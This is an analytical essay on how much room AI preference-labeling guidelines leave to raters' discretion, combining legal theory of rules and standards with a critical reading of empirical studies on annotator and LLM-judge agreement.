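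Hannikainen et al. also ran a game in which two players had an incentive to give matching answers without communicating. This made them rely more on the literal meaning, which people with different moral views can easily agree on. Raters are often in a similar position because they work separately and developers check whether their labels match. The participants weren't labeling model output, so the comparison is an inference, but it suggests that rewarding agreement encourages literal reading. Raters could then agree almost perfectly in penalizing the links that the newer model had checked. Literal reading also doesn't help raters agree on cases that the text doesn't settle.

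*Purposes in law and in life* concludes from four experiments with laypeople and lawyers that people don't equate a law's purpose with the intentions that gave rise to it, or with the good ends it could serve. An author who leaves a guideline's purpose unstated therefore can't count on raters to infer the intended one and follow it when the text fails to settle a case.

### Are raters free to choose in a hard case?

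Hart held that the rule does not dictate a judge's decision in the penumbra. Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that law also contains principles, which bind judges when no rule settles the case. A rule either applies or it doesn't, whereas a judge must weigh a principle against other principles. Dworkin's best-known example is an 1889 case from New York, in which a man poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statutes on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused it to him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

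Dworkin used the example of a sergeant to distinguish weak from strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion. He may have to think hard about who they are, but he isn't free to take his friends instead. If he is ordered to take any five men, he has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for the choice. Dworkin thought judges in hard cases have only weak discretion.

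On this view, a rater can't treat every gap in a guideline as permission to follow personal taste. In the headache pair, the rater has to weigh the principle of helpfulness against the principle of referring people to experts. A rater who prefers the aspirin response because it is friendlier hasn't weighed them. The sky pair is closer to the order to take any five men, since no principle in the guideline favors either length.

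But Dworkin's judges use statutes and past decisions to learn how much weight a principle carries, and they look for the account of the law that best justifies this record. A rater who has a list of principles but no record doesn't know how much weight to give each one. The headache pair may have a best answer, but conscientious raters will still choose differently if they have no shared material for working it out. The training data will then look much as if the raters had been free to choose. Access to earlier rulings would make the raters' position more like that of Dworkin's judges.

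Hart answered in a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published after his death. He accepted that law contains principles but maintained that, even with them, some cases remain unsettled. This seems right for labeling, at least when the principles are as few and general as "be helpful" and "avoid harm".

### Annotation as interpretation

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* approaches the problem through hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation that grew out of the study of biblical and classical texts. In the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's version, readers bring expectations from their own time and culture to a text and work out what it requires by relating it to the case before them, so understanding the text and applying it are not separate steps. Understanding is also circular, because a reader needs some idea of the whole to make sense of a part, and each part can change that idea.

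The paper treats each preference judgment as a "miniature hermeneutic event". The rater interprets the user's message, relates it to the principles, decides which principle has priority if they conflict, and picks a response. In the headache pair, how dangerous the aspirin seems depends on what the rater imagines about the user, and a rater thinking about harm will notice that the message gives no age. The label records only the final choice, so the paper recommends that raters or models also record their reasons, as a judge does in a written opinion, so that others can review them.

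This account explains how two careful people can start from the same principle and reach different verdicts. It is less useful for deciding what to fix, because it treats every judgment as interpretation, even the easy choice between a proper explanation of why the sky is blue and the remark that it's basically just physics. An author can at least use Hart's distinction between core and penumbra to find the cases that need work.

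The paper also argues that checks on fixed preference pairs can miss how a model applies principles when it writes its own answers. Neither response in the headache pair asks the user's age, so a test on that pair can't reveal whether the model would ask. The paper bounds the possible error as follows:

|R_gen − R_disc| ≤ 2 × L_max × TV

R_gen is the average loss (a score for misaligned behavior) on the model's own responses, and R_disc is the average loss on the fixed ones. L_max is the largest possible loss for one response. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of responses differ in distribution, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and TV is 0.1, the bound limits the difference between the averages to 0.2. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when the loss can't be negative, so the limit here is actually 0.1. The bound limits the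 size of the error but isn't evidence that an error exists, and it would hold even if the principles left nothing to interpret.

### Cases that a sensible author leaves open

Even an author who could foresee every case would not write a rule for each. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, compares the costs of two ways of making law. With a rule, such as a fixed speed limit, lawmakers decide what is allowed before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, a court decides afterwards, when it judges what someone did. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Lawmakers create a rule once, but people must interpret a standard each time it comes up. Deciding in advance is therefore worthwhile for common cases but often not for rare ones.

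For labeling, a new rule saves time overall if

n × s > F + R × r

Here n is the number of judgments that the rule affects and s is the time it saves on each. F is the time it takes to write the rule, R is the number of raters, and r is the time each rater needs to learn the rule.

Suppose a rule takes ten hours to write and saves two minutes per judgment. If raters could learn it instantly, it would make up for the writing time after 300 judgments. With three raters per pair, that is 100 pairs, or about one in 400 in a dataset the size of NVIDIA's. But if 6,400 raters each spend a minute learning the rule, it takes 3,500 judgments, or about one pair in 35, to make up for the time spent. With 20 raters, it would take only 310 judgments. These times are invented, but they illustrate why a rule for rare cases can take more time than it saves when many raters have to learn it.

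Wrong and inconsistent labels also do harm. A rule about nerve agents may be worth writing even if only two prompts in the dataset mention them, because one bad label could do real damage. A sensible author would therefore omit rules for cases that are rare and harmless, and for cases on which raters already agree. For example, a guideline can reasonably leave open whether an answer about cleaning bricks with diluted acid belongs in a drugs-and-weapons category, if such questions hardly ever come up. But it needs a rule about length, because responses differ in length in nearly every preference pair.

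It can also make sense to wait before writing a rule when nobody can judge that type of case well without examples. Waiting does less harm in labeling than in law. Drivers need to know the speed limit before they set off, but a developer can collect some labels, see where raters disagree, write the rule and have the raters label those cases again. In the meantime, raters can learn the standard from corrections, as the BeaverTails raters did.

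Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A 100-word limit would be a very simple rule. The BeaverTails advice on harmlessness, with its five unranked criteria, is more detailed but leaves more for raters to decide.

### How many cases stay open?

None of these arguments establishes how many cases a guideline will leave undecided. They are all consistent with a guideline that fails to decide one preference pair in a million, or half of them. Waismann's argument concerns possible cases, while a dataset contains only the cases that came up. The regress shows that some judgment must remain outside the text, but every rater may make that judgment in the same way. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that common cases should not stay open, but only if authors know which cases are common and act on that knowledge.

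According to course notes from Pomona College, Hart objected that the legal realists exaggerated how much judges decide for themselves. He replied that a law can be unclear in some applications without being unclear in most. People follow most laws easily because it's clear how they apply.

The share of cases a guideline leaves open also depends on the prompts. The same rule against offensive language leaves raters little to decide on recipe requests but a great deal on jokes. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* nevertheless begins with the claim that general principles "rarely" determine their own application in concrete cases. Only a count of actual cases can support that claim, because it is about frequency.

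## How often do stated principles fail to pick the better response?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, which its researchers believe is the first empirical study of this kind of discretion, checked each preference pair in two public datasets against 21 principles. The principles picked a response in about half of the pairs in one dataset and about two in five in the other.

### Sorting the pairs

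The method applies one principle at a time. For each preference pair, a judge decides which response better follows the principle, or that neither clearly does. The verdict becomes a number:

Pref(c) = 1 if principle c favors response A, −1 if it favors response B, 0 if it favors neither

Multiplying the numbers for two principles shows how they relate. The product is 1 if they favor the same response, −1 if they favor different ones, and 0 if at least one of them favors neither. Every preference pair then falls into exactly one of three cases:

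- Consensus: Pref(c) is not 0 for at least one principle, and Pref(c) × Pref(d) is never −1. Some principle favors a response and no principle favors the other one.
- Conflict: Pref(c) × Pref(d) = −1 for at least one pair of principles. Two principles favor different responses.
- Indifference: Pref(c) = 0 for every principle. No principle favors either response.

The following table applies this to ten invented preference pairs and three principles. A dash means that the principle favors neither response.

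| Request | Response A | Response B | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Case | Rater chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boiling an egg | Gives four steps | "No idea" | A | – | – | Consensus | A |
| 2. Chest pain | Call an ambulance | Wait until Monday | A | A | A | Consensus | A |
| 3. Revenge on a neighbor | Talk to him | Slash his tires | – | A | – | Consensus | A |
| 4. Mole changing color | See a dermatologist | Ignore it | A | A | A | Consensus | B |
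| 5. Headache | Take an aspirin | See a doctor | A | – | B | Conflict | B |
| 6. Opening someone's lock | Explains how | Refuses | A | B | – | Conflict | B |
| 7. Dispute with a landlord | Drafts a letter | See a lawyer | A | – | B | Conflict | A |
| 8. More sleeping pills | Names a dose | Ask a pharmacist | A | B | B | Conflict | B |
| 9. Why the sky is blue | Two sentences | Three paragraphs | – | – | – | Indifference | B |
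| 10. Poem about autumn | Rhymes | Doesn't rhyme | – | – | – | Indifference | A |

The three principles decide four of the ten pairs, leaving the other six to the rater's discretion. This sorting doesn't depend on the rater's choices, which matter only for the paper's two main measures of how raters use their discretion.

Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater chose the response that the principles opposed:

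DA = P(the rater's choice opposes a principle, given that there is a consensus and the rater has a preference)

In the table, the rater went against the consensus only on the mole, so DA is 1/4, or 25%.

Principle supremacy measures how often one principle prevails over another when they conflict:

PS(c over d) = P(the rater sides with c, given that c and d favor different responses and the rater has a preference)

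"Refer to experts" and "be helpful" favor different responses in pairs 5, 7 and 8. The rater sided with "refer to experts" in 5 and 8, so its supremacy over "be helpful" is 2/3, and the reverse is 1/3. The rater sided with "avoid harm" in both of its conflicts with "be helpful" (6 and 8), so its supremacy over "be helpful" is 1. "Avoid harm" and "refer to experts" never conflict, so supremacy is undefined between them.

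The researchers turn these results into a ranking, similar to chess ratings. They give each principle a weight w, choosing the weights so that 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c − w_d)) is as close as possible to the supremacy of c over d. Reward models use the same formula to compare two responses. In the table, "refer to experts" gets a weight about 0.69 higher than "be helpful", because the formula gives 2/3 for that gap. A principle that wins all its conflicts gets an infinite weight. "Avoid harm" does so here after only two wins, so a ranking based on few conflicts can be misleading.

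Supremacy also doesn't show why the rater chose a response. The choice in pair 8 counts as a win for both "avoid harm" and "refer to experts", even if the rater thought only about an overdose. In pair 7, the rater may just have liked the letter.

### Two datasets and one judge

The researchers used 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They left out the helpfulness part because its examples depend more on style and correctness than on balancing broad principles.

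The other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, comes from Peking University and is related to BeaverTails. Raters compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also gave a single overall preference that weighed the two (Ji, Hong et al., 2025). The test data contain 16,422 entries.

Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind its labels, so the researchers borrowed 21 starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public for chatbot principles. They include being as helpful as possible, avoiding racist and sexist remarks, never endorsing conspiracy theories, and supporting democracy.

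For each principle, the judge, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, saw the prompt and both responses and named the response that followed the principle better. It could also answer that neither clearly did or that the principle was irrelevant. Because language models sometimes favor whichever response they see first, GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 42 judgments per pair. Its judgment changed with the order in 0.7% of cases on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the researchers excluded those cases.

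### How large the area of discretion was

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Area of discretion (conflict plus indifference) | 49.3% | 60.9% |

According to the paper's text, principles conflict on 15–20% of pairs, but that range is slightly too high for PKU-SafeRLHF. Most undecided pairs involve indifference, as in the sky pair, rather than conflict, as in the headache pair. Indifference accounts for two-thirds of undecided pairs on HH-RLHF and more than three-quarters on PKU-SafeRLHF, so looking only at conflict misses most of the pairs left to discretion.

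In both datasets, each of the 21 principles, taken alone, favored neither response in more than half of the pairs. This is unsurprising for narrow principles, since a rule about conspiracy theories doesn't apply to a question about picking locks. It is more surprising for "be helpful", which one would expect to favor one response in most pairs.

Indifference was common in PKU-SafeRLHF even though its creators tried to make the responses in each pair differ. For each first response, they generated ten candidates for the second, kept the three least similar to the first, and chose one of those at random. But two responses can be worded very differently and still be equally good under every principle, as two polite refusals might be.

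The principles may fail to favor either response even more often in ordinary chatbot data. Both datasets consist largely of prompts meant to bring out harmful answers, where principles about cruelty, racism and harm are most relevant. The same 21 principles would presumably be enough to pick a response in fewer pairs if the dataset were full of recipes and programming questions.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* claims that general principles rarely determine their own application. If that means they rarely pick a response, these figures don't support it. On HH-RLHF, the principles picked one in every other pair. One could answer that they still didn't apply themselves, because GPT-4o interpreted each one first. That is true, but "rarely" in that sense has little to do with how often a list of principles leaves the rater without an answer.

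### Which principles won

When principles conflicted on HH-RLHF, the responses raters chose agreed most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They agreed least often with the principles favoring helpfulness, obedience to the user and free speech. This fits the task, since the labels were about harm. Every principle agreed with the chosen response in some conflicts and disagreed in others.

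The paper's text describes the same pattern for both datasets, but its ranking for PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't match that description. "Be helpful" ranks first for the overall preference and 11th for the safety label, so raters' priorities depended heavily on which question they were answering. Obedience, avoiding professional advice, and avoiding a human-like identity ranked lowest for the overall preference.

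The conflicts were often less dramatic than they appear in the list. One of the most frequent in PKU-SafeRLHF was between being helpful and not acting as if the AI had a human identity. This conflict would arise if a chatbot gave good travel tips but added that it loved visiting Rome last summer, even though the prompt involves no moral or political dispute.

The researchers infer from the mixed results that "the human annotator" made full use of their discretion. But many people labeled these datasets, and the analysis treats them as a single annotator. Suppose two-thirds of the raters always put expert advice above helpfulness, and the rest always do the reverse. The supremacy of expert advice would be 0.67, as in the invented table, even though every rater was consistent. Because each pair has only one label, the measure can't distinguish this from raters who each decide case by case.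 Nor can the study show whether raters disagree with one another more on conflict and indifference cases than on consensus cases.

### Labels that go against a consensus

In HH-RLHF, the human label differed from the consensus in 28.9% of consensus pairs, or roughly 345 of 1,190. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rates were 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Random labels would have differed from the consensus in 50% of pairs.

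The paper calls such labels arbitrary. A summary from Harvard's engineering school, *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, goes further and claims that annotators "often override what the written rules would suggest". The annotators couldn't have overridden the 21 principles, because they never had them. Those at Anthropic mostly interpreted "harmless" as they saw fit, and those at Peking University worked from a handbook of 19 harm categories. The same objection applies to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, which treats these labels as cases of misreading or ignoring the text.

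Some raters will have chosen against a consensus of the principles because they followed their instructions. *Constitutional AI* explains that Anthropic's raters judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, depending on the task. In the egg pair, only "be helpful" favors a response, so the principles are in consensus. That consensus doesn't help a rater who has to pick the less harmful response, because neither four steps for boiling an egg nor "No idea" is harmful.

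The same problem may explain why the helpfulness labels have the highest arbitrariness in PKU-SafeRLHF. Raters had to judge helpfulness solely by quality, clarity and relevance. By those criteria, a clear explanation of how to poison a neighbor should be rated above a muddled refusal. A consensus based on avoiding harm would favor the refusal, so the correct label would be counted as arbitrary.

Ordinary inconsistency could account for many of the remaining labels. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes an earlier project related to PKU-SafeRLHF, reports that raters agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons, 66.53% of safety comparisons and 61.65% of comparisons that combined the two. If every helpfulness comparison has one right answer and each rater independently misses it 19% of the time, two raters will agree on 0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69 of the comparisons, matching the reported figure. If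 the consensus were always right, such raters would oppose it 19% of the time, close to the 20.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF. For safety, the same calculation gives 21%, well above the measured 14.0%.

The comparison is rough, partly because pairs with a consensus are probably easier than average. It still suggests that 14% to 20% doesn't necessarily mean raters were defying the stated principles. HH-RLHF's 71% match with the consensus also seems less alarming given that Anthropic's own researchers and their raters agreed 63% of the time.

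PKU-SafeRLHF may also look better than HH-RLHF because an OpenAI model helped to produce its labels. Ji and colleagues had found that human raters working alone labeled inconsistently even after extensive training, so they showed raters of PKU-SafeRLHF a GPT-4 analysis of each response, with a recommended safety label. GPT-4 also did the initial quality check on 20% of the labeled data, and a batch was accepted if at least 80% passed. If GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o judge safety similarly, the low arbitrariness partly reflects agreement between two related models. The detailed handbook may also have helped, and it isn't possible to separate the two effects using the published figures.

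### How much depends on the judge

The definitions rely on an "oracle" that perfectly judges how well each response follows each principle. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o is not a perfect judge and that applying even a principle like "reject cruelty" can require discretion. They argue that a specific principle still leaves less room for discretion than a general question about which response is safer. That seems right for a rule against helping with illegal activity, but less so for one about respecting non-Western perspectives.

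One of the paper's examples from HH-RLHF shows how debatable GPT-4o's verdicts can be. A user insists that companies shouldn't hire mentally ill people because they are unreliable. In the first response, the assistant asks whether a person should be reliable in a job. In the second, it argues that hiring people with untreated mental health problems for certain jobs is a really bad idea. GPT-4o favored the first response on avoiding harm and avoiding professional advice, and the second on being confident. It found no difference on supporting marginalized groups or on human rights, although the human rights principle includes protection against discrimination. Many people would say that both of these principles favor the first response.

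A single questionable verdict can also move a pair from consensus to conflict. In another example, a user remarks that having some people on top and others at the bottom is how America works. In GPT-4o's verdicts, five principles, including human equality and the common good, favored a response about unequal opportunity. Only "avoid professional advice" favored the alternative, a question about whether the user believes that social classes are natural. Neither response gives professional advice in any ordinary sense, but without that verdict the pair would have counted as a consensus.

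With 21 principles, even rare errors add up. Suppose one principle favors response A and the other 20 are irrelevant, but the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly favoring B on each of those 20. Errors alone would then turn 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of such pairs into conflicts, which is more than the total share of conflicts in either dataset. The real error rate is unknown, and errors on similar principles would tend to occur together, which would make the effect smaller. But the definition still counts a doubtful verdict on a marginal principle as much as a clear verdict on a central one.

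The wording of GPT-4o's instructions has the opposite effect. The model could answer that neither response *clearly* followed the principle better, so small differences were recorded as indifference. If it had been forced to choose A or B every time, there would have been no indifference, and most of those pairs would probably have become conflicts. The amount of discretion therefore depends partly on how large a difference must be to count.

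The researchers also asked several models which response was better, without giving them any principles. GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, which is unsurprising because its own verdicts had created the consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, did so in 9.3% of cases on HH-RLHF and 6.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 15.6% and 7.7%. Part of what counts as a consensus of principles is therefore presumably just GPT-4o's own view. (Whether models learn the priorities of human raters is a separate question.)

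### How much depends on the list

Adding a principle to a list can only raise the share of conflicts or leave it unchanged, because principles that already conflicted still do. It can only lower the share of indifference or leave it unchanged, and the share of consensus can go either way. The paper describes a trade-off in which adding principles reduces indifference but probably increases conflict, while removing controversial principles or making them more specific reduces conflict but may increase indifference.

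Suppose the developer in the invented table adds the principle "be brief". This favors the short explanation of the blue sky, so pair 9 moves from indifference to consensus. But it also favors "No idea" over four steps for boiling an egg, so pair 1 moves from consensus to conflict. If the responses in pairs 2, 3, 4 and 10 are equally long, there are now four cases of consensus, five of conflict and one of indifference, so the area of discretion is still six pairs.

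However, arbitrariness (DA) has doubled to 2/4, or 50%, although no label has changed. The rater who chose three paragraphs about the sky now opposes a consensus, as does the rater who chose the response telling the user to ignore the mole. The 28.9% figure for HH-RLHF could likewise rise or fall with another list of principles.

The 21 statements are also an odd choice for estimating how much a working guideline leaves open. One puts the common good above individual preferences and rights, while another puts individual liberty above collective welfare, so the two will nearly always conflict when both are relevant. A third opposes censorship even of harmful or offensive content, which can conflict with the principle against racist and sexist remarks. Such contradictions are reasonable in statements meant to start a public discussion, but they would likely cause problems if a developer put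 all the statements into a guideline.

The list also omits topics that working guidelines cover, such as length and clarity, and has no equivalent of the BeaverTails rule that an answer with advice is safer than a flat refusal. Rules like these would decide some of the pairs for which the 21 principles favored neither response.

The list also does not rank its principles. Under a strict ranking, the highest-ranked principle that favors a response would decide every conflict, and discretion would remain only in the indifference cases, which make up 33.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper mentions that some developers use such rankings but leaves them outside its scope. A strict ranking would also ignore the size of the differences, as in Mercor's sample.

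### Is the discretion "excessive"?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* calls the amount of discretion in these datasets excessive and compares today's practice to a kangaroo court. The figures show that a broad list of principles leaves a large share of pairs undecided. Calling that share excessive requires a threshold for acceptable discretion, which the paper doesn't give. The threshold can't be zero, because the paper itself argues, using legal theory, that some discretion is necessary.

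The principles conflict in about one pair in seven, which seems modest given that there are 21 of them, unranked, and some contradict each other. Indifference is more common, but the count can't show how much of it matters. If raters choose rhyming poems over unrhymed ones about as often as the reverse, a reward model learns nothing harmful from their choices, but a consistent preference for longer answers does affect the model.

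The complaint about missing oversight has better support, since neither dataset marks which labels rest on discretion. The paper recommends that developers document discretionary decisions, give reasons for them, and publish measures of discretion alongside their datasets. This would be useful whether the principles leave 10% or 60% of cases undecided.

A further study could replace the borrowed principles with the guideline that raters actually used. The PKU-SafeRLHF handbook, much of which has been published, defines 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Applying the same method to that text, with several judges instead of one, would give a better estimate of how much those raters had to decide for themselves.

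## How often do careful readers of the same rule reach different verdicts?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* relied on one model to decide which response each principle favored. Another way to measure how much discretion a rule leaves is to give several competent people the same rule and cases, and count how often their verdicts differ. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. But like any measure based on disagreement, the count misses cases the rule leaves open but readers agree on out of shared habit, and it includes cases where readers differ only because one of them made a mistake.

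### Expert panels

Experts make good test readers because they are less likely than other raters to disagree through ignorance of the subject. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses from conversations involving severe symptoms such as psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were desirable, kappa would be between about 0.42 and 0.54, and a more uneven split would lower it.

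OpenAI had written detailed guides to ideal and undesired behavior in such conversations, but it doesn't say whether the clinicians used them. If the clinicians judged by their own professional standards, the figure measures disagreement among them rather than gaps in OpenAI's guides.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, each physician read a conversation, a model's response and one written criterion, and marked whether the response met it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They also cite the original HealthBench paper's range of 55–75% for agreement between physicians. That is lower than the roughly 78% their own figure implies, probably because the range comes from a score that gives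 "met" and "not met" equal weight, although 77% of the verdicts were "met".

The 22.5% disagreement rate leaves the number of open cases very uncertain. Exactly two physicians judged nearly every case. If physicians never made mistakes, and each was equally likely to give either verdict on a case the criterion left open, two of them would disagree on half of the open cases, so 45% of all cases would be open. But if every case had a right answer and each physician independently missed it 13% of the time, they would disagree about as often with no open cases.

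Borgohain and Mariathas looked for what drives the disagreement. A few badly worded criteria were not the main cause, since knowing which of the 34 criteria a physician was applying explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement. (All 34 could still be about equally vague.) Nor did a few unusually strict or lenient physicians account for much of it. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty, and these tags were more informative:

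| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only a real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians therefore disagreed no more when medicine had no settled answer. This may be because a criterion can still decide the verdict, for instance by requiring the response to admit the uncertainty, just as a neutrality rule decides the death penalty pair. Missing context did matter, as expected from the headache pair, where nobody knows the user's age. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation, so the cause of most disagreements remains unknown. Some may occur because physicians' judgments vary from day to day. No physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis for only 53% of borderline breast biopsies.

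Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, where three psychiatrists used a shared, calibrated rubric to rate 360 responses on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for graded ratings on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and agreed most about attention-deficit disorder, although clinical guidance on the latter is less prescriptive. Some psychiatrists also scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different clinical philosophies, centered on safety, keeping the patient engaged, and culture.

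Results for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be suicidal, suggest that experts can agree about suicide when they work from a suitable text. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who had calibrated their use of its rubric. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the rating form had 30 items, each tied to a single criterion and accompanied by brief guidance. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier round in which 15 clinicians had received only limited training in the rubric. Their ratings matched 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% on whether it took appropriate action.

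Those percentages include agreement by chance and the 0.77 does not, so the later group very likely agreed more. The developers had also narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from these changes and how much from training. Calibration can also teach raters shared habits that aren't written in the form. Still, a rater checking whether a chatbot asked about suicidal plans has less room to apply their own clinical philosophy than one scoring a response's overall safety from one to five.

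### A stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for cases likely to expose problems in a model spec, whereas expert panels judge the cases they are given. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forced a choice between the two values. For instance, "task adherence" and "business optimization" produced a request for a paragraph, without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%.

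The researchers then added two versions of each request, slanted toward one value or the other. This gave them more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000. Twelve models answered, and the researchers used a further model-based step to score how far each answer favored or opposed the two values, from 0 to 6. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value divided the models more. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

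To relate this divergence to a written specification, Zhang and colleagues gave three LLM judges OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. They used the majority verdict and counted "ambiguous" as a failure. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Outcome for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
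|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The paper's main claim is that all five models fail 5 to 13 times as often when models disagree, but the two ends of this range use different baselines. The lower figure compares a rate of 5.1% when models disagree with 1.1% for random scenarios, a factor of 4.6. For the higher figure, all five failed 9.7% of the time on scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

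Zhang and colleagues take such failures as a sign of a problem with the text, because if five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them. They found requests for risky information where refusing violated the principle of assuming good intentions and answering violated safety rules. But five models can also all give a bad answer to a hard question that the text does settle. Zhang and colleagues give examples of real contradictions but do not count how many failures come from them. In about 95% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one of them complied with the Model Spec, so it seems to rule out every answer only rarely.

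The 17.9% in the top row may matter more to a rater. In these scenarios, the judges accepted all five answers even though the answers differed widely. For example, a user in danger asks how to build a gun from household items. All the models refuse, but only some suggest other ways to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues infer that the Model Spec isn't detailed enough to separate better answers from worse ones. The test doesn't support that inference, because it only measures whether each answer is acceptable. The answer with safety advice could still be better under a general instruction to be helpful.

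The three judges often disagreed about compliance. Any two gave matching verdicts on 68–77% of 5,000 responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42. They differed partly in strictness. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. They also read particular passages differently. For example, one user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The o3 judge accepted the response because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. A human rater could defend either reading, because the requirement doesn't specify whether omissions can make an answer inaccurate.

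LLM judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to gaps in a text. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded safety policies without changing their meaning, for instance by putting the exceptions first. This changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. Between 18% and 43% of all the verdict changes they observed were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. The Model Spec therefore probably leaves less open than a kappa of 0.42 between LLM judges suggests.

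### Counting the ambiguous items

Some datasets allow a more direct count of borderline cases. ASSEBench contains records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and human raters gave each of the 1,476 records in its safety part both a strict and a lenient label. The two labels differ for about 10% of these records, which Weng and colleagues call ambiguous. The verdict on an ambiguous record depends on how much risk the rater tolerates. A policy that states its threshold clearly would decide many of these cases, but one that only prohibits "unsafe" behavior would leave most of them to the rater.

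LLM judges' verdicts also depend on the threshold. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, four judges changed 32–71% of their verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. These percentages can't be compared with the 10%, because the researchers built their ASSEBench sample so that half the records were ambiguous.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled political texts themselves, using instructions for 14 published studies and 100 texts from each, without discussing difficult cases. On average, two of them agreed on 99% of the labels for negative campaigning but only 53% for emotive rhetoric, about what coin tosses would produce. Some of this disagreement reflects thin instructions, most of which they had reconstructed from the published articles with the help of a language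 model. When they clarified the instructions for one study, chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The same three people wrote and applied the new version, so they may have shared an understanding that it didn't state. But several language models, which had only the written instructions, also agreed with them more after the revision.

For the texts that stay open, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Suppose each of N texts gets a label Y of 1 or 0, and A is 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't. The share of texts labeled 1 then lies between these bounds:

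lower bound = (1/N) × Σ (1 − A) × Y

upper bound = (1/N) × Σ [(1 − A) × Y + A]

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as 0, and the upper bound counts every one as 1. If 15 of 100 chatbot responses are ambiguous and raters mark 20 of the other 85 as unsafe, between 20% and 35% of the responses are unsafe. The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts, so for yes-or-no labels it measures the area of discretion.

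Nobody has to review every text to estimate that width. Researchers can let disagreement among several language models provide a first guess (Â) for each text, check a random subset by hand, and correct the guesses:

Ã = Â + (S / P(S = 1)) × (A − Â)

Suppose the models disagree on 120 of 1,000 responses, which are therefore flagged as ambiguous. A check of 100 responses chosen at random from the 1,000 then finds three more ambiguous responses than were flagged in that sample. Since one in ten responses was checked, those three represent about 30 in the full set, and the estimate rises from 120 to 150 ambiguous responses, or 15% of the total.

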